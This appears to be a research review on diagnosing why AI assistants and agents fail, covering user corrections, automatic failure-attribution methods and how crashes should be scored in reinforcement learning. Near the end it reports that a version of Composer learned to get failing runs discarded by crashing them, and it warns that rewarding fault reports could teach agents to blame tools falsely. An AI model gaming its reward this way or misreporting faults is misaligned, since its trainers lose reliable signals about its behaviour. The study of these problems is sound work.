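Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models in 2%. The people who played the assistant also asked in 2% of their turns, so the models' rate isn't low by that standard. But the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. These comparisons are rough because the tasks in the three datasets differ.

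The researchers could count restarts only in WildChat, because the other datasets don't identify users. Among people with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repairing or rephrasing a request from the previous 30 minutes. A developer who reads each session separately would miss this evidence, since a restart looks like an ordinary first request.

Corrections also tend to follow one another. In WildChat, the probability that a user's turn addressed a failure was 0.12 at the start and 0.30 if the user's previous turn had also addressed one. In Bing Chat, the corresponding probabilities were 0.08 and 0.32. The researchers conclude that early failures lead to later ones, but a difficult request or a demanding user could also produce several corrections in a row.

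A repeated correction can still help diagnose the failure. If the shopper says clearly "I meant the blue bottle" and the order doesn't change, a misreading becomes less likely, and the developer should check the tools.

### Predicting trouble from the request

The researchers then trained a model to predict the user's next reaction from the request alone. Given two conversations, only one of which led to a particular reaction, the model picked the right one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This model could therefore detect some warning of trouble in the request, but not much.

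They used similar predictors to build a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. For some messages, such as "I need to remove a heart", the model should ask for clarification. For others, it should offer a follow-up question or just answer. The best of seven models, Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored 27%, and the average was 23%. A model that never asked anything would score 24%, because about a quarter of the test messages need no question. When a message did need one, the models asked an appropriate question only 2.2% of the time.

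Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% when a predictor decided whether to add an instruction to ask. Very similar predictors chose the test messages, so the gain might be smaller on other messages.

A low score on RIFTS doesn't always mean that a model ignored an ambiguity. One message labeled as needing clarification asks for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. The wording is reasonably clear, but the model may lack up-to-date information. The benchmark bases its correct answers on predicted user reactions, and a user may react the same way whether the request was ambiguous or the model lacked the ability to fulfill it.

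The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones seem to do better. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 2,000 opening messages from WildChat. Models flagged 21.7% of its replies for going ahead without clarification, compared with 39.5% of the original replies. But the share that gave too much rose from 17.2% to 27.9%.

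An earlier paper, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), compared models with people more directly, using human conversations about emotional support, language learning and charitable giving. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote a reply from the same conversation history. Its replies were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarification, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement.

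Shaikh and colleagues partly blame training on human preferences, although one of their comparisons is mixed. In the emotional support conversations, a model asked follow-up questions in 20.0% of its messages without this training and 16.0% with it, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%.

### When users don't complain

Potts and Sudhof also estimated how many failures pass without a complaint. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it found a failure in 62,557. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in another 9% the signs were mixed. A developer who looked only for clear complaints would find just the remaining 12%.

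The most common type of invisible failure is the walkaway. According to the definitions reprinted in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), its signs are an unmet goal, an incomplete final answer and no further message from the user. Any cause could lead to a walkaway, but two other common types are better evidence of the cause. In a "silent mismatch", the model pursues a different goal from the user's, but plausibly enough that nobody objects, which suggests misread intent or an ambiguous request. In a "confidence trap", the user accepts a wrong answer because the model sounds sure of it, which usually suggests an execution error.

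The 79% figure is less certain than it looks because the user sent only one message in 63% of the conversations. Someone who got a perfect answer might also leave after one message, so the label in these conversations depends entirely on the judge's opinion of the answer. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also excluded conversations that ended in an immediate refusal, so their figures don't cover people who left because of one.

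The labels also haven't been checked against human judgments. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether a conversation had failed, their agreement had a kappa of 0.84 if they worked from a list of signals that models had already extracted, but only 0.62 if they read the conversation itself. Working from the same list can lead both models to make the same mistakes, which also count as agreement.

With the newer models, failures fell from 41.7% of replies to under 10%. Most of the newer models' failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user saw the new replies or could complain about them.

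Users may even correct an AI less when it is making more mistakes. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1. In each pair, one partner (the helper) saw a pattern of four pieces and described it to the other (the worker), who had to find the pieces among 24 and arrange them. In half the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress.

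Earlier studies of human pairs found that people ask more questions and confirm more often when they lose a shared view. In this experiment, pairs without a shared view solved fewer puzzles, but they also made fewer repairs and asked for fewer clarifications. Counting only corrections would therefore have made the less successful conversations look smoother.

GPT-4.1 contributed to this by ignoring some attempts to check. When one person asked "is that right?", it replied that it couldn't see their progress and moved on to the next piece. Poelitz and colleagues also cite 2016 research in which people were less willing to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI. They warn that other models may produce different patterns.

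### From a complaint to a cause

In ordinary chats, refusals probably explain few of users' reformulations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined responses from WildChat and from LMSYS, a set of chats in which people compared models. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses, and were about as common before negative feedback as before positive feedback or a randomly chosen turn. These chats don't show whether the same is true of agents, which also encounter broken tools and blocked actions.

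Even recognising feedback is difficult. Two annotators sorted user turns into positive feedback, four kinds of negative feedback and no feedback, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.60. GPT-4o-mini chose the correct label 49% of the time and found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback. Praise can also be misleading, since some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request.

A complaint may also concern something the user never mentioned. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The model hadn't misread anything, even though the reply looks like a correction. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 47.9% of the feedback in the paper's sample as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. A human reviewer checked a sample of these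 classifications and considered 86.1% correct.

Studies of coding agents differ on whether a reply that supplies missing information counts as pushback. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to use a different port number, and the new number appeared nowhere in the files or the request. *SWE-chat* (2026) counts this reply as a correction, and therefore as pushback against the agent. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) doesn't count it as pushback, because the agent could not have had the information. The second rule is more useful for diagnosis because it separates missing details from the agent's mistakes. But the "corrected" label in *SWE-WhatIf* still covers both misunderstandings and work that the agent did wrongly.

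A dislike button gives even less detail. *Wink* (2026), a paper on a system that helps coding agents recover from mistakes, reviewed runs that users had disliked and found ignored instructions, endless loops, malformed tool calls and agents that carried on as if a failed call had worked.

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from complaints. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had criticised, either with the criticism or from the original request alone. A reward model scored the version that used the criticism higher in only 48% of comparisons, even when its input included the criticism. They concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal.

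Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges instead. They inserted errors into good answers and asked models to improve them. A small model, Qwen3-8B, fixed 49.2% of the errors without feedback. This rose by 10.3 percentage points with feedback indicating only that something was wrong, by 16.7 with feedback identifying the problem, and by 31.6 with feedback explaining the solution. A reply such as "That's wrong" is therefore useful, but much less so than a correction such as "I meant the bottle".

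When a stronger model had fixed an error only with feedback, a judge model preferred the corrected answer over the uncorrected one in just 54.6% of cases. The figure was 34% for complaints from real chats, but this is weaker evidence. The automatic check of whether a problem had been solved agreed poorly with human reviewers on these complaints (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors).

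Users may also blame the wrong party. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about an AI that was told to make money and hacked bank accounts to do it. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some participants blamed the programmer, and those with more experience of AI often blamed the user's poor prompt. Many participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, distinguished the code from the people responsible for it.

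These participants judged other people's scenarios, so they may react differently when their own request fails. But if blame depends partly on what someone knows about AI, two shoppers could explain the same lost order differently.

### Reading someone else's conversation

Annotators and judge models have a further disadvantage because they only overhear the conversation. They cannot ask what someone meant, as a participant can, and speakers choose their words to suit what their partner already knows. If the shopper writes "the same colour as last time", an annotator who cannot see the earlier order can only guess the colour.

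*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) reviews evidence that overhearers understand a conversation less well than the people in it. It also reports a small pilot using a game in which one player describes a picture and the other reconstructs it. Three annotators saw 90 moments from past games, half of which were moments when the original player had asked for clarification, and decided whether they would ask for it at each one.

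Individual annotators chose to ask in 36% to 85% of cases, and the average kappa between pairs of them was 0.18. It fell to 0.06 when Madureira and Schlangen included the original player's decisions. Some of this disagreement would probably remain even if everyone had played the game, since people differ in how readily they ask. The pilot therefore can't isolate the effect of overhearing, but it shows that one person's decision to ask is a poor standard for judging another's.

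Access to the full trace partly makes up for this, but it should help a judge model more with finding a tool fault than with working out what the shopper meant.

Misunderstandings are hard for an outside observer to spot, even when both speakers are human. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025), Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues studied 200 online conversations in which one person helped another with Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Three computer science students marked where mismatched assumptions disrupted the conversation, which Sarkar and colleagues call friction.

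The students found friction in 61% of the conversations, including 32 of the 60 that solved the problem and 90 of the 140 that did not. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, so friction alone is weak evidence that a conversation failed. The students often disagreed about where friction occurred. Their pairwise F1 scores ranged from 44 to 66 out of 100 when any overlap between two marked passages counted as a match, and from 14 to 26 when the score depended on how closely the passages overlapped.

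GPT-4o scored 51 on the more lenient measure, within the human range. It found 71% of the passages that the students had marked, but it marked 495 passages, compared with their 266. It was also more likely to miss friction late in a conversation or friction that nobody had openly tried to repair.

In one case it missed, the helper suggested checking a connection with the program nmap. The other person asked "how about nmap?", wanting to know how to use it. The helper took this as a suggestion and replied that they had already suggested it.

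Two Linux experts compared 64 of GPT-4o's explanations with the students' and rated 58% as equivalent, 34% as somewhat similar and 8% as different. In one conversation, the helper told the other person to "try" a command, and that person typed "try" as part of it, so the computer couldn't find the command. GPT-4o detected the friction but missed that a misread instruction had caused what looked like a technical error.

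## How well can automatic methods find the cause?

Reading failed runs by hand is too slow for a busy system, so researchers have built automatic methods to identify the step where a run went wrong and sometimes the kind of cause. On long traces, most of these methods find the exact step in fewer than half of runs. They also identify some causes far better than others. In one test on retail conversations, a method that identified most of the misaligned plans identified none of the under-specified requests.

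### Which step counts as the cause?

Many of these methods share a test set called Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, also give a formal definition of the step to look for. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, keep everything before step *t*, and replace the action at *t* with a correct one. Call the resulting run *τ*ₜ. Step *t* is a decisive error if this turns failure into success. A run can have several decisive errors, so Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest:

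*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*ₜ) = 0 }

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step after which the run can no longer succeed:

*t*\* = min { *t* : every possible continuation after step *t* fails }

The two definitions can point to different steps. Suppose the store uses one agent to prepare changes and another to check them:

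1. The preparing agent looks up the order and finds the blue bottle in the catalogue.
2. It drafts the swap, but enters the item number of the green bottle.
3. The checking agent, whose job is to compare item numbers with the catalogue, approves the draft, and the software makes the change.
4. The preparing agent tells the shopper that the blue bottle is coming.

The decisive error is step 2, because the right item number would have got the shopper a blue bottle. But the run could still have succeeded after step 2 if the checker had caught the mistake. Failure became inevitable at step 3, since the store allows only one change per order. A developer could reasonably work on how the agent copies item numbers, based on the first definition, or on the checker, based on the second.

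Neither definition is easy to apply. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agents also act correctly after the repaired step, so repairing an early step can remove unrelated later mistakes. This makes early steps more likely to be identified as the cause. Chen and colleagues require every continuation to fail, but a model that acts partly at random might recover from almost any position, and no number of re-runs can rule that out. In practice they also consider each component's role, so if a component is supposed to catch errors, they attribute the failure to the step where it misses one.

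### Asking a judge model to read the trace

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a judge model, GPT-4o, to find the decisive error:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names the responsible agent and the step.
- Step by step: the judge sees the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then splits that half again until one step remains. A log of 128 steps takes seven decisions, and a wrong one can't be undone.

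Of the 184 runs, 126 have at most 10 steps and come from teams of agents that a program assembled. The other 58 have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One. The table shows how often the judge was right when it didn't know the correct answer to the agents' task.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
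| All at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the generated teams, all three methods found the step less often than random choice would. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, probably because the judge could compare all the agents' behaviour, but the judge struggled to pick out one step from a long log. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's step accuracy was close to zero. Giving the judge the correct answer to the task usually helped, and raised the step-by-step method's step accuracy to 25.5% on the generated teams.

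These methods are more useful when a developer needs only a rough location. On the Magentic-One runs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the decisive error 43.1% of the time. All three methods correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that was most often responsible across the whole set, though they were often wrong about individual runs.

A more capable judge doesn't always do better. Bi and colleagues repeated the all-at-once and step-by-step tests with newer models. On the Magentic-One runs, GPT-5.1 found the faulty step 24.1% of the time when it read step by step, but only 3.5% when it read everything at once. On their own set of 303 runs with inserted failures, step-by-step accuracy fell from 8.9% with GPT-4o to 1.3% with GPT-5.1.

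The task is hard partly because researchers disagree about which step is the right answer. The labels in Who&When usually mark the first mistake. Bi and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.1's diagnoses on that set and found that many pointed to a later step in the same chain of errors, such as a failed check or the submission of the final answer. Small differences between papers also mean little. With the step-by-step method and GPT-4o, Bi and colleagues found the labeled step in 17.2% of the Magentic-One runs, about twice the figure Zhang and colleagues reported.

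Bi and colleagues improved on these results by dividing the question into smaller ones. Their system, AgentScope, uses their graph of the run to check for one kind of failure at a time. It keeps every candidate until the end, when a judge chooses the one that best explains the outcome. With three different models, AgentScope found the inserted step in 28% to 35% of runs and the kind of failure in 42% to 46%. A judge that had the same list of kinds of failure but read the whole trace at once found the kind in 18% to 21%.

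Other methods trace how each step's output affects later steps. *FALAT* (2026) searches these dependencies in stages, then checks the steps around its first answer in case it picked a plausible but harmless error. *DeFA* (2026) combines the content of each step with a record of how errors spread, and improves accuracy at finding the exact step by 6 to 7 points on runs that include images or other media. This approach suits misunderstandings because, as *DeFA* points out, a failure may become visible only in the final answer even though the decisive error was in an earlier interpretation.

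### Counting across repeated runs

A developer can run the same task many times and look for actions that are more common in failed runs, instead of reading one trace closely. Software engineers call this spectrum analysis. They run many tests on a program and look for code that failing tests use more than passing ones.

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, adapted the technique to agents. Their system, FAMAS, runs the failed task 20 more times. A language model then converts each log into a list of entries that record the agent, its action and the result, and merges entries that mean the same thing. The basic score for an action is

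*S* = ½ × [ *F* / (*F* + *F*′) + *F* / (*F* + *P*) ]

where *F* is the number of failed runs that contain the action, *F*′ the number of failed runs that don't, and *P* the number of successful runs that do. The first fraction is the share of failures that include the action. The second is the share of runs with the action that failed.

Suppose an agent receives "cancel my order and get me the blue one" ten times, and fails six times:

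| Action | Failed runs (of 6) | Successful runs (of 4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 6 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Cancels the order | 5 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Tells the shopper to buy a blue bottle separately | 5 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Offers to swap black for blue | 1 | 4 | 0.18 |

The score ranks the cancellation above the harmless lookup, but it can't separate the cancellation from the advice that always follows it, because both appear in the same runs. The score also works only if some runs succeed. If the agent cancelled the order in all ten runs, looking up the order and cancelling it would both score 1. A tool that is always broken would cause the same problem.

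FAMAS multiplies the basic score by several weights. One weight is higher for actions that the agent repeated in the original failed run. With Ge and colleagues' settings, it is 7.6 times as high for an action that occurs twice as for one that occurs once. This helps when an agent keeps making the same bad search, but it could hide a mistake that happens only once, such as a cancellation.

FAMAS identified the decisive action in 54 of the 184 Who&When runs (29.3%), compared with 19.7% for the best of Zhang and colleagues' judges. It reached 41.4% on the Magentic-One runs. The comparison somewhat favours FAMAS because FAMAS merges equivalent actions. If an agent made the same bad search at steps 3 and 21, FAMAS only has to identify the search, whereas a judge has to identify the right step.

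Each diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, most of it spent repeating the task and processing the logs. A store would also need a test copy of its systems, since it couldn't cancel a real order 20 times.

### Repairing a step and running it again

Counting shows only which actions accompany failure. To test whether an action caused the failure, a developer can replay the run from the suspected step with a different action. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes several such methods, including DoVer, which edits an agent's messages or plans.

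Canale and Soulis turned this test into a score for judge models. The judge reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action:

score = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

If four of the five runs succeed with the replacement and one succeeds with the original action, the judge scores 60 points.

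Thirteen models tried to diagnose 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with an average of 51.3 points, while GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth. There were five failures that no model could repair. The ranking is unreliable because no difference between models remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and because the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting.

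This kind of score is harder to get by guessing. Canale and Soulis cite a study in which always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. But when they forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

However, a repair can work at a step other than the one where the original mistake happened. In the green bottle example, replacing the checker's approval with a rejection could save the order, although the error came one step earlier. Canale and Soulis also excluded runs that ended because of infrastructure errors, so their results on the 62 failures don't show whether the models can recognise a tool fault.

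Replay also requires an accurate copy of the earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one several times and continued with a fixed set of actions. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. The saved states didn't include the position of the random number generator that determined when tools failed. Restoring that position too made every copy match the original run.

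The final outcomes matched even when the steps in between didn't, so a developer who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem. Canale and Soulis avoid this problem by using an environment with no randomness and checking that every recorded result reappears exactly. A real shop, where stock levels change and outside services fail, is much harder to restore.

Some methods predict the effect of a repair instead of running it. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*. They graph how information passes between agents and estimate each agent's importance with Shapley values, a game-theory method that averages how much a member adds to every possible version of a team. They then simulate what would have happened if a suspected agent had worked normally. They report a step accuracy of up to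 36.2%.

Their reason for reversing the arrows in the graph is hard to follow. They say that causes run in the opposite direction to information, but in their own example, one agent passes incomplete data to another, whose analysis then fails, so the cause and the information run in the same direction. Reversed arrows would help someone trace a symptom back to its source, but that doesn't make them causal. Nobody ran the simulated repairs, so they have the same weakness as Bonagiri and colleagues' predicted outcomes.

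### Checking the trace against constraints

Barke and colleagues give their judge model evidence to work with before it reads the trace. Their method, AgentRx, has four stages:

1. A program converts the logs into a common format.
2. A language model writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy. Some come from the tool schemas and any written policy, and apply to the whole run. Others come from the user's request and the trace up to the current step.
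3. AgentRx checks the constraints at each step. Every constraint has a guard, which determines whether it applies at that step, and an assertion that must then be true. A program checks assertions about numbers and formats, and a language model checks those about meaning. Each violation goes into a log with the evidence for it.
4. A judge model reads the trace, the log of violations and the checklist of yes/no questions, then names the critical step and one of the nine categories. It can disregard a violation if the rest of the trace explains it.

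In one of the paper's examples, a tool returns the details of a T-shirt and the agent tells the shopper that 11 options are available. A constraint checks this number by counting the options in the tool's result, which shows that the agent is wrong. In the shop, a guard might be "this step calls the exchange tool", and the assertion might be "the new item has the colour that the shopper agreed to". A call with the green bottle's number would violate the assertion, and the evidence would be the catalogue entry and the shopper's yes.

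The table compares AgentRx with the same judge, GPT-5, working without the violations or the checklist.

| Set | Step, judge alone | Step, AgentRx | Category, judge alone | Category, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 29.9% | 39.3% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Cloud | 80.2% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 59.5% |
| Magentic-One | 32.6% | 35.6% | 35.6% | 42.4% |
| Mixed | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

Barke and colleagues' main figures are sometimes higher because they use the best of several versions for each set and measure. Their 82.5% for finding the right step in the cloud set, for example, comes from a version with the checklist but no violations. Cloud runs have a median of only three steps, so the right one is easy to find. Magentic-One runs have a median of 33, and there AgentRx rarely improved on the judge at finding the exact step, but it reduced the average error from 22.5 steps to 12.4.

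The gains also depend on the model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the violation log improved category accuracy by about 6 to 9 points on the retail and cloud sets but made little consistent difference on the other two. A cheaper version of AgentRx writes all the constraints at once and costs $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

### Which causes leave a violation

For the retail runs, Barke and colleagues also report accuracy separately for each category, with and without the violation log. The judge had the checklist in both cases and diagnosed every run three times. Combining their percentages with the number of runs in each category gives these counts:

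| Category | Runs | Correct without the log | Correct with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 1 | 0 of 3 (0%) | 2 of 3 (66.7%) |
| Intent–plan misalignment | 6 | 1 of 18 (5.6%) | 11 of 18 (61.1%) |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | 8 | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | 8 | 18 of 24 (75.0%) | 16 of 24 (66.7%) |
| Under-specified user intent | 13 | 0 of 39 (0%) | 0 of 39 (0%) |
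| Intent not supported | 2 | 0 of 6 (0%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| Invention of new information | 1 | 0 of 3 (0%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |

(The last column adds up to 45.3%, slightly less than the 47.0% that Barke and colleagues report overall.)

Without the log, the judge used adherence failure as a catch-all and almost never recognised a tool fault or a misaligned plan. With the log, it diagnosed many of these cases correctly. This is the best evidence so far that automatic checks can help separate misunderstanding from process breakdown, but it rests on only one run for tool faults and six for misaligned plans. A success rate of four in six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 90%. The misalignment category also includes some poor plans based on a correct reading of the request.

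AgentRx missed all 13 runs with under-specified requests, so this failure is less likely to be bad luck. If it could recognise a quarter or more of such cases, it would be unlikely to miss all 13. These runs make up a third of the retail set, so AgentRx can't score above 67% there until it recognises some of them.

A violation is a conflict between what the agent did and something on record, such as a schema, a rule or an earlier tool result. Missing information doesn't produce that kind of conflict. For example, when the agent changes the backpack instead of the bottle, the item number is valid, the backpack is on order and the shopper has agreed, so every constraint based on those facts holds. Nothing in the trace shows that the shopper meant the bottle, which is the fact that would reveal the mistake.

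A different constraint could catch this case by requiring the agent, when a request fits more than one item, to name the items and ask before changing anything. But either the store's policy would have to contain this rule, or the model that writes the constraints would have to identify the second reading. Barke and colleagues' checklist already has the judge check whether a specific piece of required information is missing, and that wasn't enough. In Hou and colleagues' test of ambiguous questions, the hard part was also coming up with the possible readings.

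### Two kinds of wrong diagnosis

The violation log can also mislead the judge. Barke and colleagues describe two ways in which this happened.

In a cloud run, a database query failed because the endpoint had a problem, which is a tool fault. But most of the violations in the log concerned how the agent made the query, such as whether it used a predefined query and chose the right cluster, so they pointed the judge towards the wrong type of failure. A developer who trusted this evidence would change the agent's queries and leave the endpoint broken. To reduce such errors, AgentRx has an optional stage in which a language model removes constraints that are likely to raise false alarms.

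In a Magentic-One run, the violation was real but came too late to be the cause. The coordinating agent wrongly believed that a PDF had been downloaded and planned accordingly. At step 51, a content filter blocked the run, and the agent gave an unsupported final answer. AgentRx mistook the model's error for a policy block, diagnosing "guardrails triggered" when the correct label was invention of new information.

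### What full traces add

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer can't reliably find the cause from these logs. For instance, if an agent ignores the blue bottle, its output doesn't show whether it overlooked the shopper's message or never received it, so the test of available information also requires the agent's input.

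The TraceElephant benchmark therefore records the full input to every model call, along with the agents' instructions, tools and settings. It contains 220 failed runs from three systems: Magentic-One, a second system that assembles a new team for each task, and a single coding agent. The judge in the main tests is an agent that can search the trace. The table shows its accuracy when it is given the correct answer to the task.

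| What the judge could see | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and inputs, without system details | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and system details, without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |

The full trace improved step accuracy by 76% in relative terms. Letting the judge re-run the system from a suspected step and test a change raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. In Magentic-One runs, the judge found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third. A misread request usually happens near the start, so misunderstandings may be especially hard to diagnose, although Chen and colleagues don't report results by cause.

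These accuracy figures are limited by the reliability of the human labels they are measured against. When Chen and colleagues' annotators first worked independently, their agreement on the decisive step was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They then discussed the uncertain cases and agreed on one answer for each. Zhang and colleagues' annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous, and looks for ways to train diagnostic models without them.

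Most methods also return only one cause. In their survey of multi-agent systems, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption of a single cause because real failures can have several interacting causes. If the agent enters the green bottle's number and the tool also loses the update, such a method would find only one of these faults.

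## How should feedback in training depend on the cause?

Reinforcement learning for agents often gives each run one score at the end and applies it to every step. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2 this way, giving every token the model produced in a run the same final reward. If the shop's agent looks up the order, proposes the swap and then enters the green bottle's number, this kind of training discourages all three steps.

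Some of this averages out over many runs. The agent also looks up the order in successful runs, so training encourages that step as well as discouraging it. But more runs don't correct the problem if scoring regularly penalizes the agent for failures it didn't cause. If one tool often loses updates, training can discourage the agent from using it, even though the agent used it correctly.

### Eight runs and two crashes

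A common training method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the formula for a run's group-relative advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where *r*ᵢ is the run's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Training makes the actions in a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

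Suppose the agent attempts the blue bottle task eight times. It succeeds in four runs and misreads the request in two. In the other two, the sandbox crashes (the isolated environment where the run takes place). A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The developer can count the crashes as failures or exclude them:

| | Each success | Each misreading | Each crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes count as failures | +1 | −1 | −1 |
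| Crashes excluded | +0.71 | −1.41 | No effect |

In the first row, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. In the second, only six runs remain, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47.

If crashes count as failures, half of the negative feedback goes to runs where the agent may have done everything right. If the agent had just proposed the swap when the sandbox crashed, training makes it less likely to propose the swap next time. Excluding the crashes puts all the negative feedback on the misreadings. Training then reinforces each success slightly less, because successes are more common among the remaining runs.

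The developer has to exclude the crashes before calculating the mean. Otherwise they still lower it, and each misreading gets −1 instead of −1.41.

A single crash does the most damage when the agent has otherwise mastered the task. If seven runs succeed and one crashes, counting the crash as a failure gives it an advantage of −2.65, while each success gets only +0.38. Excluding the crash leaves seven identical scores, so every advantage is zero and the model correctly learns nothing from the group.

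Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation because that magnifies trivial differences between equally correct runs. Without the division, the advantages in the table would be +0.5 and −0.5 if the developer counted the crashes, and +0.33 and −0.67 if not. Crashed runs that were counted would still receive half of the total negative advantage.

### Which crashed runs to discard

Agents run their own code, so they can cause a crash themselves. When Pu and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, they separated these crashes from server faults. If the agent wrote an infinite loop or used up its own memory, the run scored 0. If the server flagged the crash as a server fault, for example because another run had used up the memory, they removed the run before scoring.

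Other open projects exclude slightly different sets of failures. *ClawGym II* (2026) discards runs with explicit sandbox failures, such as HTTP errors or a sandbox that doesn't start. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) ignores temporary infrastructure and network errors but gives zero reward for timeouts, unreadable output and running out of memory.

Applying one rule to every timeout is risky, as the KwaiKAT team found when it trained a coding agent. Its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes servers whose disks were so full of software images that sandboxes slowed down and timed out, which spoiled 6–7% of runs. In a sample of early runs, about 16% contained at least one failure that the sandbox caused. The team had first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. After the team repaired the sandbox, the error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed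 about a tenth as often.

Discarding crashed runs would not have been enough, because some faults didn't cause a crash. Wrong system settings made the grading program judge another 6–7% of samples incorrectly, which in effect reversed their rewards. Developers have to find and repair faults like this, since they don't show up in the run's status.

Pu and colleagues report that their earlier training runs stopped improving at about 47% of tasks completed, while comparable training reached 73–74% after they made their servers reliable. They can't tell how much of the improvement came from excluding faulty runs and how much from having fewer faults. They also didn't record how many runs they excluded, and the server only uses a rule of thumb to identify what caused a failure.

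Excluding crashed runs can also create a bad incentive. In the example above, a misreading scores −1.41 but a crash isn't scored, so a failing model can avoid the penalty by getting its run discarded, as a version of Composer learned to do. When Pu and colleagues trained a second model to repair software, they gave −0.2 to runs that crashed, timed out or produced no usable change, and 0 to a wrong change. This removes the incentive to crash, but it also penalizes the model when the server caused the failure.

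### Faults that the agent can handle

A fault can be useful for training if the agent can continue after it. *ME-VLM* (2026) keeps failed actions in the run so that the model can learn to check its work and recover. The KwaiKAT team deliberately trains with missing software, temporary command failures and truncated output.

If the agent can't recover from a fault, it should earn a reward for reporting the fault honestly. Suppose the exchange tool loses the update, but the agent looks up the order again, sees the black bottle and tells the shopper that the change didn't save. The task has still failed, so a score based only on the database would be the same as if the agent had promised a blue bottle. A separate reward for the report would encourage the agent to check the order. Anthropic applies the same principle in its impossible tasks, which reward a model only for accepting failure.

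But rewarding every such report would teach the agent to blame its tools. So the grader needs to check the report against the tool's logs, or developers need to insert the fault themselves so they know whether the report is true.

### Correcting or relabelling a misread request

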